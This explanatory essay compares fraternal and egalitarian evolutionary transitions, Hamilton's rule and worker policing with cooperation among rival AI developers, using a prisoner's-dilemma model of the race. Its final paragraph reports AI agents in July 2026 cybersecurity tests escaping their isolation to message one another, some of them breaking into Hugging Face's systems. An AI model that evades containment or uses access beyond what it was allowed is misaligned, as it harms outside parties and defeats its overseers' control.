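# Fraternal and egalitarian major transitions, and cooperation among unrelated AI developers

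## What are fraternal and egalitarian major transitions?

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects became colonies in which most members never breed. A bacterium settled inside another cell, and its descendants are the mitochondria that supply energy to the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, the units are similar and genetically related, like the cells of one body. In an egalitarian transition, the units are different and unrelated, like the mitochondrion and its host cell, and all of them continue to reproduce.

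Major transitions are a subject in evolutionary biology, but they raise the general problem of how parties with good reason to compete come to act as one. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, faced a version of this problem in 2026, when several of their leaders called for slower development and each company had reason to fear slowing down alone.

### The puzzle and the list

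A human body consists of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them work for the body and leave no descendants after it dies. This needs explaining because natural selection seems at first to work against any such merger. Selection acts on fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves compared with its competitors. In a group whose members help one another, a member that takes help and gives none keeps the resources it would have used to help, so it tends to leave more offspring than its neighbours. Biologists call such a member a cheat, though the word implies no intention and can apply even to a bacterium. Over the generations, cheats should multiply until little help remains.

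John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gathered the cases into one list in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. It had eight entries:

- replicating molecules came to live in compartments;
- separate genes joined into chromosomes;
- RNA gave up most of its work to DNA and proteins;
- simple cells gave rise to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and internal structures such as mitochondria;
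- sexual populations arose from asexual ones;
- single cells formed animals, plants and fungi;
- solitary animals formed colonies with sterile castes;
- primate societies became human societies with language.

Twenty years later, *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) dropped sex as a separate entry and added plastids. These structures carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, and they also descend from free-living bacteria.

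The list includes some transitions that are not mergers, such as language, because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. The biologist David Queller remarked that their book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, keep to the cooperation half. They count only the events that produced a new kind of individual, which leaves out the genetic code, sex and language.

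### Queller's two kinds

Queller distinguished the two kinds in a 1997 review of the book and returned to the fraternal kind in a 2000 paper. The names come from the motto of the French Revolution, "liberty, equality, fraternity". The blog post *David Queller on individuality* explains that liberty stood for organisms that stay on their own. Equality and fraternity stood for the two ways organisms join together.

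The distinction depends on relatedness (*r*), which measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a given gene. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for strangers. Explaining egalitarian transitions also requires the idea of symbiosis, a close and lasting association between organisms of different species. Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* compares the two kinds of transition. The table below paraphrases that comparison, and its last row, on the greatest hurdle, comes from Queller's earlier work.

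| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria in a cell, genes on a chromosome, partners in sex |
| Units | Alike; one can replace another | Unlike; one cannot replace another |
| Do some members give up reproducing? | Yes | No |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
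| How the whole grows more complex | Members with the same genes develop differently | Members with different genes combine |
| Greatest hurdle | Finding an initial advantage | Controlling conflict |

Most of this follows from relatedness. A liver cell and a sperm cell in one body carry the same genes, so the liver cell's genes can reach the next generation even though the liver cell cannot. Its sterility therefore does those genes very little harm. But if a partner with no kin in the group stops reproducing, its line ends, so every partner in an egalitarian merger has to keep reproducing. Szathmáry accordingly names fairness in reproduction as the main control on conflict in these mergers, whereas Queller gives mutual dependence in his comparison. The two answers are compatible, because partners that can reproduce only together, and at the same rate, have little to gain from conflict.

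The two kinds of transition differ in their initial advantage. Two identical cells that stick together can each already do whatever the other does, so at first they gain only size. West and colleagues mention that this can help clumps of cells evade predators or make better use of the substances they release. But members of one species divide up the work only after the group has formed, so the large gains from specialising cannot explain why they joined. Members of different species are already specialised when they join. Some marine flatworms, for example, have no digestive tract and live off bacteria inside their cells, which provide a service the worms could never have performed themselves.

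Fraternal and egalitarian transitions therefore face different obstacles. Relatives have few conflicts of interest, and the difficulty is finding a reason for them to stay together. Unrelated partners often have an obvious reason from the start, but each can gain at the other's expense.

Biologists still use this division. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) calls the two routes "staying together", for genetically identical individuals, and "coming together", for unrelated and functionally different ones. It also stresses that many associations are at intermediate stages and show no sign that they will ever complete the transition. Often the partners separate and find new partners each generation. Selection then cannot act on the partnership as a whole, because no partnership lasts long enough to have descendants,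 and it still favours whatever benefits each member separately.

### When does a group become one organism?

West and colleagues set two conditions for a major transition. The first is mutual dependence, where units that could once reproduce alone can now reproduce only as part of the larger unit. The second is negligible within-group conflict, meaning that a member can gain almost nothing by acting against the group's success. When both hold, biologists can analyse the group as a single organism.

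Applying both conditions takes some judgement. Mutations still produce cancers, so even an animal's body contains some conflict, and the practical test is whether biologists can ignore it. Dependence has to be judged relative to a particular group. West and colleagues give the example of a male lion, who needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, but does not form a single organism with them. The relevant question is whether the lion's own cells could reproduce without one another. Similarly, nearly every company needs electricity, but that does not merge it with the power station.

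On this account, a transition has two steps. Individuals form a cooperative group, and then the group transforms into a more integrated whole, usually through division of labour so extreme that members can no longer live alone. Biologists understand group formation fairly well and transformation much less well. The gap is widest for mergers between species, where West and colleagues say there is no formal theory of what removes conflict. This makes it harder to draw lessons about unrelated partners.

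Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds a stage called maintenance between formation and transformation. In Bourke's terms, two parties are in potential conflict when different outcomes would best spread their respective genes, and in actual conflict only when this shows in their behaviour. An inability to tell close kin from distant kin can be enough to prevent potential conflict from becoming actual.

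The biologist Jacobus Boomsma rejects the idea that every cooperative group is moving through the two steps. In Boomsma's view, as Bourke summarises it, transitions begin only in groups where no outsiders' genes enter after the group is founded. Open societies never turn into organisms, however elaborate they become. Bourke agrees that the first many-celled organisms faced no internal conflict, but argues that insect colonies did, for example over who would replace the founding queen. The dispute is about how relatives merged, so it applies only loosely to unrelated partners. Still, if Boomsma is right, the success of a loose alliance is not evidence that its members are merging.

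### Near misses

West and colleagues list groups that have completed a major transition and groups that have not. The table below shows those that have not, although all of them cooperate, some very elaborately.

| Group | How its members cooperate | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dictyostelium* slime moulds | Single cells gather into a body that spreads spores | No | No |
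| Legumes and rhizobia | Root bacteria supply nitrogen and the plant feeds them | No | No |
| Squid and *Vibrio* | Luminous bacteria help to camouflage the squid | No | No |
| Social aphids | Some aphids defend others that breed | No | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Workers raise the colony's young | Yes | No |
| Humans | People divide labour, often among strangers | No | No |

Slime moulds come closest to looking like an animal. When conditions turn harsh, thousands of separate cells crawl together and build a stalk that lifts spores for dispersal, and the cells in the stalk die. But the same species can live as single cells for many generations without building a stalk, so the cells do not depend on the group. Cells within the group also conflict enough for selection to favour cheats. Slime moulds do not fit neatly into either route, because their cells are alike, as in a fraternal transition,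 but come together instead of staying together. No species that forms groups this way has become permanently multicellular.

Legumes and rhizobia are unrelated species that have benefited each other for millions of years without becoming one organism. The plant can still grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and selection can still favour bacteria that take the plant's food and return little nitrogen.

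The aphids and the bees show that negligible conflict and dependence can each occur without the other. An aphid colony has negligible conflict, but the breeders can manage without their helpers. *Melipona* bees cannot manage alone, yet between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit from cooperating cannot by itself make up for lower relatedness, because a transition requires eliminating the conflict itself.

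Human societies are the most disputed entry. West and colleagues conclude that they meet neither condition. People can leave one society, have children in another, and prosper at their neighbours' expense. But Szathmáry keeps human societies with language on the revised list, citing large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Szathmáry also counts new ways of transmitting information as major transitions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of papers on whether human society is, or may become, a higher-level individual, and describes these questions as controversial. On West and colleagues' stricter test, human society has not made the transition, and neither have companies and states, which are human groups.

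### Two laboratories

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of the trouble that cheats cause. Suppose two AI laboratories of equal strength must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards a more powerful model or hold back while safety research catches up. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

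If a laboratory's rival holds back, racing earns it 5 and holding back earns it 3. If the rival races, racing earns it 1 and holding back earns it 0. Racing earns more in both cases, so both laboratories race and each ends up with 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these four numbers in well-known computer tournaments. Their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) creates the dilemma. It also matters that 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0, since otherwise the two could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

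Sources disagree about whether the real AI race has this form. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the developers' choice, and reported that signatories of a petition from inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the same kind of matrix for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, but objects that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the payoff of 5 is too high and racing may not be in a laboratory's interest. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the label, which strictly applies only where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

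A model of two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) falls between these positions. When the firms are level, both pause while their systems are not too far above a safety threshold, and both race once their systems are well beyond it. Faster safety research alone does not eliminate the outcome in which both race. But both always race under a narrower range of conditions if the firms bear some of the losses they would otherwise leave to society.

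This last result is close to what one would expect from biology, since both kinds of transition change the payoffs. Kinship gives each party a share in the other's score. When partners can reproduce only together, neither can take 5 and leave the other with 0.

Rival AI developers do not fully match either type of transition in Queller's table. They resemble one another, as the units in a fraternal transition do, so they have little to gain from pooling different skills. They are also unrelated, like the units in an egalitarian transition, so kinship does not restrain them. They therefore seem to face the main difficulty of each route. A developer and the company that makes its chips look more like an egalitarian pair. None of the biologists cited here compares rival developers with merging organisms. The nearest work, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*,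 is about whether people and AI might together form a new individual. The comparison is therefore only an analogy, and it has to be tested against what the companies actually do. Can rival AI companies or states use ownership, contracts or dependence on common suppliers to create what kinship and shared reproduction supply in nature? If they cannot merge, how much cooperation can they sustain?

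## How does kinship turn many organisms into one?

A gene can reach the next generation through any body that carries a copy of it. Suppose a gene makes an ant feed her mother's young instead of laying eggs. The ant has no offspring to pass the gene on, but the brothers and sisters she helps raise may pass on more than enough copies to make up for that. Biologists call this kin selection. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition for it in 1964, and that condition is the starting point for explaining every fraternal transition.

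### Hamilton's rule

Suppose an animal can either help a relative to raise *B* extra offspring or raise *C* offspring of its own. Natural selection favours helping when

(relatedness to those helped × *B*) > (relatedness to own offspring × *C*)

Each side of the inequality measures how much of the helper's own genetic material reaches the next generation. The table works through three cases.

| Whom the helper raises | Relatedness to them | Relatedness to own offspring | Selection favours helping when |
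|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 1 | *B* > *C* |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 1/2 | *B* > *C* |
| Half siblings | 1/4 | 1/2 | *B* > 2*C* |

A worker who gives up two offspring must therefore raise more than two full siblings, or more than four half siblings, to pass on more of her genes than she would by breeding. Clones and full siblings have the same threshold, because an insect whose mother mates with one male for life is as closely related to her mother's offspring as to her own. In ants, bees and wasps this is true only on average, because males hatch from unfertilised eggs, which makes a female's relatedness 3/4 to a full sister and 1/4 to a brother.

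Textbooks often write the rule as *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has. Helping a full sister must then give her more than two extra offspring for each one the helper gives up. The two versions agree because those extra offspring are the helper's nieces and nephews, whose relatedness to the helper is only 1/4.

The rule concerns help that leaves the helper with fewer offspring. Unrelated animals also cooperate when each gains directly, as some ant queens do when they found a nest together.

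### Why a larger benefit is not enough

Helpers evolve when Hamilton's rule is satisfied, but West and colleagues argue that this is not enough to produce a new organism. The helpers must also have nothing to gain by working against the group, which depends on the two relatednesses being equal.

A worker in a colony of half siblings might be able to raise five of them by giving up two offspring of her own. Weighted by relatedness, helping gives her 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 and breeding gives her 2 × 1/2 = 1, so selection favours helping. If she could then lay two eggs of her own but would raise three fewer siblings, she would gain 1 and lose 0.75. Selection would favour laying the eggs, even though the colony would produce one fewer offspring. Among full siblings she would gain 1 and lose 1.5, so selection would favour not laying them.

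A larger benefit makes such opportunities rarer, but a helper's own offspring still count twice as much to her as half siblings do. When she is equally related to her siblings and her own offspring, she does best by whatever produces the most young in total, and so does every other helper. This is why West and colleagues hold that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness. They do not discuss companies, but by analogy a larger joint profit would make rivals more willing to cooperate while still leaving each with reasons to defect.

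Even full siblings have some conflicts that clones lack. Bourke separates the decision to help from other decisions a young insect might face, such as whether to develop as a queen or a worker. A larva that becomes a worker lets a sister breed in her place, so she gets nieces and nephews (relatedness 1/4, or 3/8 for a sister's young in ants, bees and wasps) instead of offspring (1/2). This difference causes the wasteful surplus of would-be queens in *Melipona* bees.

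The other decision is whether to replace the founding queen. The worker who takes over gets offspring instead of siblings and loses no relatedness, but the remaining workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings, and the old queen gets grandoffspring instead of offspring. In a clone, relatedness is always 1, so no cell has an evolutionary interest in which cell reproduces, which makes the body a much clearer case than the colony.

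### Starting again from one cell

Clones do not stay identical, because every cell division can introduce a mutation. At the mutated gene, the new cell's relatedness to its neighbours is 0, even if the rest of their DNA is the same. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster and do less work will multiply at its neighbours' expense, which is how cancers begin.

Most animals limit the damage from selfish mutations by growing from a single cell, a stage biologists call a bottleneck. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. A selfish mutation that arises in the liver or skin dies with the body. If it arises in cells that make eggs or sperm, some offspring inherit it, but each of them grows from one cell and therefore carries the mutation throughout its body. The mutant cells then have no cooperative neighbours to exploit, so the mutation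 gains from cheating for only one generation, and a body made entirely of mutant cells does badly against normal bodies.

The amount of cheating that can arise before the next bottleneck depends on the mutation rate and the number of cell divisions. Suppose, for illustration, that one division in a million produces a selfish mutant. About one in a thousand bodies of a thousand cells would then contain a new mutant, while a body of a trillion cells would acquire about a million. The first multicellular organisms were too small for such mutants to matter, and in Bourke's account conflict became a real problem only as bodies grew larger. One defence may have been to set aside, early in development, the cells that make eggs and sperm, which leaves less time for a selfish mutant to get in among them.

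Howe and colleagues also show that a bottleneck in every generation is less common than the standard account implies. Many animals reproduce by budding or splitting, which passes thousands of cells together into the offspring. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, buds every few days but reproduces sexually only occasionally. Laboratories have kept asexual strains of the planarian flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which reproduce only by splitting, for decades, and these worms seem to function as well as sexual ones. Rare bottlenecks may be enough to reset conflict among cells, and selfish cells may need very many divisions to become established. But individual planarians from asexual populations carried more mitochondrial diversity than those from sexual populations, which suggests that selection has more variation among their cells to act on.

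A few cancers outlive the body they arose in by passing from one animal to another. These transmissible cancers occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, and they have evolved ways to avoid their hosts' defences.

Slime moulds assemble their bodies from cells that were living separately, so cheats get a new opportunity each time a body forms. A mutant that tends to become a spore, and so avoids dying in the stalk, leaves more descendants than its partners. Those descendants can exploit cooperative cells again when they next join a group. In *Dictyostelium discoideum*, the best-studied species, the average relatedness within natural groups is 0.98. By Hamilton's rule, cells this closely related should help whenever the benefit is about 2 per cent greater than the cost, which explains why a stalk can evolve. Cheating still persists, although the species has evolved ways of sorting its cells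 by kinship that reduce it.

### Which lineages made the transition?

In obligately multicellular species, cells cannot complete their life cycle alone. If equal relatedness is necessary for this, it should not occur in species whose cells gather from different places to form groups. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) tested this on 168 species in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*. Obligate multicellularity had evolved in nine of the 12 lineages whose groups form by daughter cells staying together, but in none of the five whose groups form by gathering. It is physically possible in those five, because the cells would only have to gather once per life cycle. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types as those with non-clonal groups, and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

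Five lineages is a small sample, and they may have something else in common, such as habitat. In *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020) reanalysed much of the same data by habitat. All eight lineages that became multicellular in water formed clonal groups, compared with two of the six that did so on land. Six of the eight aquatic lineages became obligately multicellular, compared with one of the six on land.

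An older explanation for the difference is that currents scatter cells in water unless they stay attached after dividing, so living in water might account for part of the pattern. Fungi, the one exception on land, support the relatedness explanation because their groups are also clonal, although they are hard to classify both by habitat and by how they form groups. Clonality is not sufficient, since three clonal lineages never became obligately multicellular.

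In eusocial insects, some colony members raise others' young instead of their own. According to West and colleagues, eusociality has likewise arisen only where offspring stay to help their parents and the parents either mate for life or reproduce asexually. Many birds and mammals with promiscuous females also have helpers at the nest, but none has evolved a permanent worker caste.

The main evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*. They collected mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants and used the family tree to infer how the ancestors mated. In all eight independent lineages they could test, the ancestral queen mated with a single male, and multiple mating came later.

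Critics dispute how much this proves. The biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial (reported in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*). Olejarz and colleagues add that if most ancestral species mated once anyway, the eusocial ones would too, whether or not single mating mattered (*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, 2015).

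This is a fair criticism of Hughes and colleagues' first result, but it does not apply to their second. Queens with more than two effective mates occur only in lineages whose workers have lost the ability to mate and found colonies of their own. Kin selection predicts that order of events. If relatedness were irrelevant, such queens should have been just as common in lineages whose workers could still leave and breed.

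Recent models have tested whether helping can evolve without single mating. The 2025 study *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* concludes that, in theory, it could evolve under double or even triple mating if colonies grew fast enough. But with the growth rate measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, eusociality could spread only under single mating. In another model, mothers underfeed their daughters, and helping can then evolve at lower relatedness. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replies that this model describes situations that have not occurred in nature. Both models address when helping spreads, which is Hamilton's question, and neither result would show that conflict among the helpers can be removed at lower relatedness.

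Relatedness seems to matter less for how elaborate a colony later becomes. In the 2024 study *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, the ancestors of ants with several worker castes had colonies more than 3.5 times as large as the ancestors of ants with one. How often queens mated did not differ significantly between the two groups of ancestors.

### Worker policing

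Honeybees are the main exception to the rule that high relatedness prevents conflict. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half sisters. Each worker can lay unfertilised eggs that become sons, but other workers destroy these eggs, a behaviour known as worker policing.

Relatedness explains why workers remove each other's eggs. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to a brother, 3/8 to a full sister's son and 1/8 to a half sister's son. If the queen has mated once, all the workers are full sisters, and a worker is more closely related to the other workers' sons than to the queen's. If the queen has mated with more than two males who father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls below 1/4. The worker then gains by removing their eggs in favour of the queen's.

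A honeybee worker has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own son, so she would do best by laying her own eggs if they survived. But policing leaves each egg almost no chance of surviving, so selection favours workers who do not lay. Only about 0.01 per cent of honeybee workers lay eggs, compared with up to 45 per cent of bumblebee workers, according to Bourke (2019), in *Inclusive fitness and the major transitions in evolution*.

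Enforcement can therefore partly substitute for kinship, but West and colleagues think it has played a limited part in fraternal transitions. Complete enforcement is hard to achieve because each increase in policing tends to bring a smaller benefit, so selection often favors an intermediate level. In honeybees, multiple mating, which favors policing, evolved after single mating had already produced workers that could not leave and breed. No group of promiscuous or unrelated insects is known to have become a permanent colony through policing alone.

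### The dispute over kin selection

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson rejected this whole approach in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010). They argued that Hamilton's method works only under narrow mathematical assumptions, for example that interactions take place in pairs and that their effects simply add up. Where it does work, they said, it gives the same answer as ordinary calculations of natural selection and is therefore unnecessary. They also argued that colonies consist of relatives because daughters stay at home, which makes relatedness a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause. The cause, in their view, is a nest worth defending within reach of food.

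They supported this with a model in which a mutation makes daughters stay with their mother and work. In the example they explored most, two workers had to raise the queen's birth rate eightfold before the mutation could spread. Eusociality therefore looked hard to evolve, and relatedness did not appear to drive it.

Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, accepted this type of model and changed its assumptions one at a time. In the original, daughters always stayed with their own mother, so the model could not test the effect of varying relatedness. They moved some daughters to random nests before the daughters decided whether to help. As relatedness fell, workers had to raise the queen's birth rate more for eusociality to evolve, and at zero relatedness even a thousandfold increase was not enough.

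They then let the mother's genes decide whether the young stayed. Eusociality now evolved under a much wider range of conditions, except among clones, where it made no difference whose genes decided. The gap between the two results measures a conflict between queen and workers, which Nowak's group had denied by describing workers as robots built by the queen. In the original model, the first worker had no effect. When one worker could provide half the benefit of two, the required increase in the queen's birth rate fell from eightfold to threefold.

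Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, answered that these variations were hypothetical and irrelevant to how eusociality evolved. In their rejoinder, *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) took Nowak and Allen to mean only that, when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. They agreed, and pointed out that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule.

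Researchers have continued to argue about the mathematics, but the simulations are strong evidence against the claim that relatedness is only a consequence. In a 2019 review, Bourke concedes that Hamilton's approach is somewhat less exact in return for being more general, but defends it as a good approximation when traits evolve by small steps. Using a separate model, Olejarz and colleagues had found that monogamy has no consistent effect on worker sterility. Davies and Gardner revisited that model in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (2018). They allowed for genes that make workers partly sterile and found that monogamy does promote sterility.

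Nowak and colleagues were right that close kinship is far from sufficient for eusociality. Many animals reproduce clonally, but Nowak and colleagues knew of only one major clonal group that had become eusocial, the gall-making aphids. They also noted that every surviving lineage with simple eusocial colonies lives in defensible nests. In Hamilton's rule, such a nest affects the benefit and cost terms, because a daughter who stays can help protect many siblings, while one who leaves may die before she has built her own nest.

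## Do rival AI developers have anything like kinship?

Kinship limits conflict in a body or an insect colony because each member's genes spread when another member reproduces. Companies have no genes, but rival AI developers share founders, methods, models and declared aims. Any of these could work like kinship if it made a company better off when a rival that shared it won.

TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the American AI industry from August 2026, covers four leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also train large general models. Fewer companies may be at the very front. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Musk conceded in July that Anthropic was ahead. By November, *AI* (Parekh,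 2026) was describing a race between Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

### Fitness, reproduction and relatedness in a company

Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a major transition without reference to what the units are made of. Natural selection needs units that vary, differences that affect fitness, and fitness that offspring inherit. A transition has happened when groups meet these conditions and their members no longer do, so gathering into groups is not enough. Clarke writes about living things, but the definition lets us ask what would fill each role in a company. The answers below are an analogy, not a result from biology.

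| In biology | Closest thing in a company | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Survival and growth | A company can grow for decades without leaving a descendant |
| Reproduction | Staff leave and found a new company, or others copy its models and methods | The original company usually owns no part of the result |
| Gene | A method, routine or aim that outlasts the people who follow it | Companies change their routines on purpose and copy them from strangers |
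| Relatedness | How much likelier than chance two companies are to have the same routine or aim | Companies have no long history of selection for helping relatives |

Growth is the easiest of these to measure. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with both companies worth around $1.2 trillion. But biological fitness is measured by offspring, so growth alone does not establish it.

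*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) follows earlier work in economics by treating a firm's routines as its genes, because they store what the firm knows and can survive a complete change of staff. Routines pass from older to younger generations, as genes do, but they also spread between unconnected organisations, so a shared routine is weak evidence of common descent.

It is also weak evidence of relatedness, which depends on sharing more than chance would predict. Suppose half of all developers follow some safety policy. If one company follows it, a second company with the same parent does so with probability 3/4. For that policy, their relatedness is (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. If every developer follows the policy, sharing it doesn't make any two of them more related than any other two. Similarly, unrelated people share most of their DNA because all humans do.

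An ant does not need to know that she is feeding her sisters, because selection over millions of years has favoured ants that feed their sisters. There have been only a few frontier AI developers, over little more than a decade, so no comparable process can have shaped them. Kinship could restrain a company only if the people who run it saw a related company's success as a gain, either in money or in what they want their own company to achieve.

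The prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories shows how large that gain must be. The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 5 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races), but each laboratory now adds to its own score a fraction *r* of its rival's score, which represents its stake in the rival.

- If the rival holds back, racing is worth 5 and holding back is worth 3 + 3*r*, so holding back is better when *r* is above 2/3.
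- If the rival races, racing is worth 1 + *r* and holding back is worth 5*r*, so holding back is better when *r* is above 1/4.

A laboratory with a stake above 2/3 does best to hold back, whether its rival races or holds back. A stake of 1/2, the relatedness of full siblings, would not be enough, because each laboratory would still gain by racing against a rival that held back. The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs, but slight goodwill towards a rival would not change the outcome under any similar payoffs.

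### Founders and staff

Much of the industry descends from OpenAI. Elon Musk helped found it in 2015 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and people who left later founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The founders took their know-how and working habits with them, so of the possible forms of kinship between developers, this one looks most like reproduction.

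The resemblance to kinship does not extend to shared gains. An animal's genes spread through its offspring, but OpenAI received no part of Anthropic when the founders left. The two companies now sell similar products to many of the same customers, and one often wins a contract at the other's expense. A researcher who keeps shares in a former employer has a personal stake in it, but the new employer does not. Common ancestry has not prevented conflict either. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024.

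Male fig wasps of some species fight, often to the death, over the females inside a single fig. In 2001, the biologist Stuart West and others compared species and found that males fought no less where they were more closely related. The amount of fighting depended instead on how many chances to mate they had. Competition between relatives for the same scarce thing can cancel out the benefit of being related, because whatever one brother gains, another loses. AI developers with a common ancestor compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. Even if they had some stake in one another, this competition would weaken its effect.

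### Methods and models

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. If the transformer were a gene, it would be very successful, and would remain so whichever company won. But Google earned nothing from the use of the transformer in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which became one of Google's most serious competitors. And because all the leading developers use the design, sharing it doesn't make any two of them closer than any other two.

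Copying a model comes nearer to literal descent. One developer can take another's published weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and continue training from there. It can also train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek combined the two methods in small models it released in January 2025. It trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on outputs from its own R1 model, so each small model had "parents" from two different companies.

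Whether the original developer gains from a copy of its model depends on how it makes money. A company that gives its weights away may benefit from wide use, for example by selling cloud computing to the people who run them, but one that sells access to its model may lose customers to a cheaper copy. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and in January 2025 it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A royalty would let the original developer gain from every copy, but it would depend on a contract between the companies and would work just as well if their models had nothing in common.

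### Safety convictions

Shared aims are the strongest candidate for something like kinship between rival AI developers, because a company that cared only about a safe outcome would not mind who brought it about. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to this, which on paper gave it a very large stake in a rival's success. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came near to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

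The leading developers have continued to express similar worries. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test frontier models. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea, but that the developers had no formal agreement to slow down.

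However, fearing the same disaster does not give a developer a stake in its rivals. The fear gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but every player in a prisoner's dilemma already wants the others to hold back. A developer may also believe that AI is safest in its own hands, which gives it a reason to race. Anthropic's new shareholders, meanwhile, profit if Anthropic does well and gain nothing from their shares if a rival builds safe AI instead. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

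Developers also need to tell which of their rivals are sincere about safety. Biologists call a gene a "greenbeard" if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Such a gene can favour cooperation even between individuals with no recent common ancestor, but a mutant that has the mark and doesn't help will exploit the rest. Safety pledges can be abused in the same way, since a company can easily sign a statement and then race anyway. Even if a company's convictions are sincere, a rival needs some way to check before it can safely act on them.

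So none of the candidates for kinship makes a company reliably gain when a related company wins. Safety convictions could do so if they outweighed the company's commercial interest. The charter shows that a developer once thought this possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic still compete.

### Copies of one model

Kinship is a much better analogy within a company than between rival companies. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, which share the same weights much as a body's cells share the same genes. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) note in *Organizing Intelligence* that copies can pass their entire working state to one another and pursue a common objective, neither of which human colleagues can do perfectly.

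Identical weights do not guarantee identical goals, though. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Both might accept either booking, or they might compete. A body's cells all gain when their shared genes spread, but a copy of a model does not gain by spreading its weights, since the developer decides how many copies to run. Its aims come from its training and instructions, and the instructions can differ from copy to copy.

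A shared goal is also not enough for agents to work well together. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of conflicting aims, lost context and faulty checking. These systems have improved since, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. Agents that do coordinate may not do what the company wants. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

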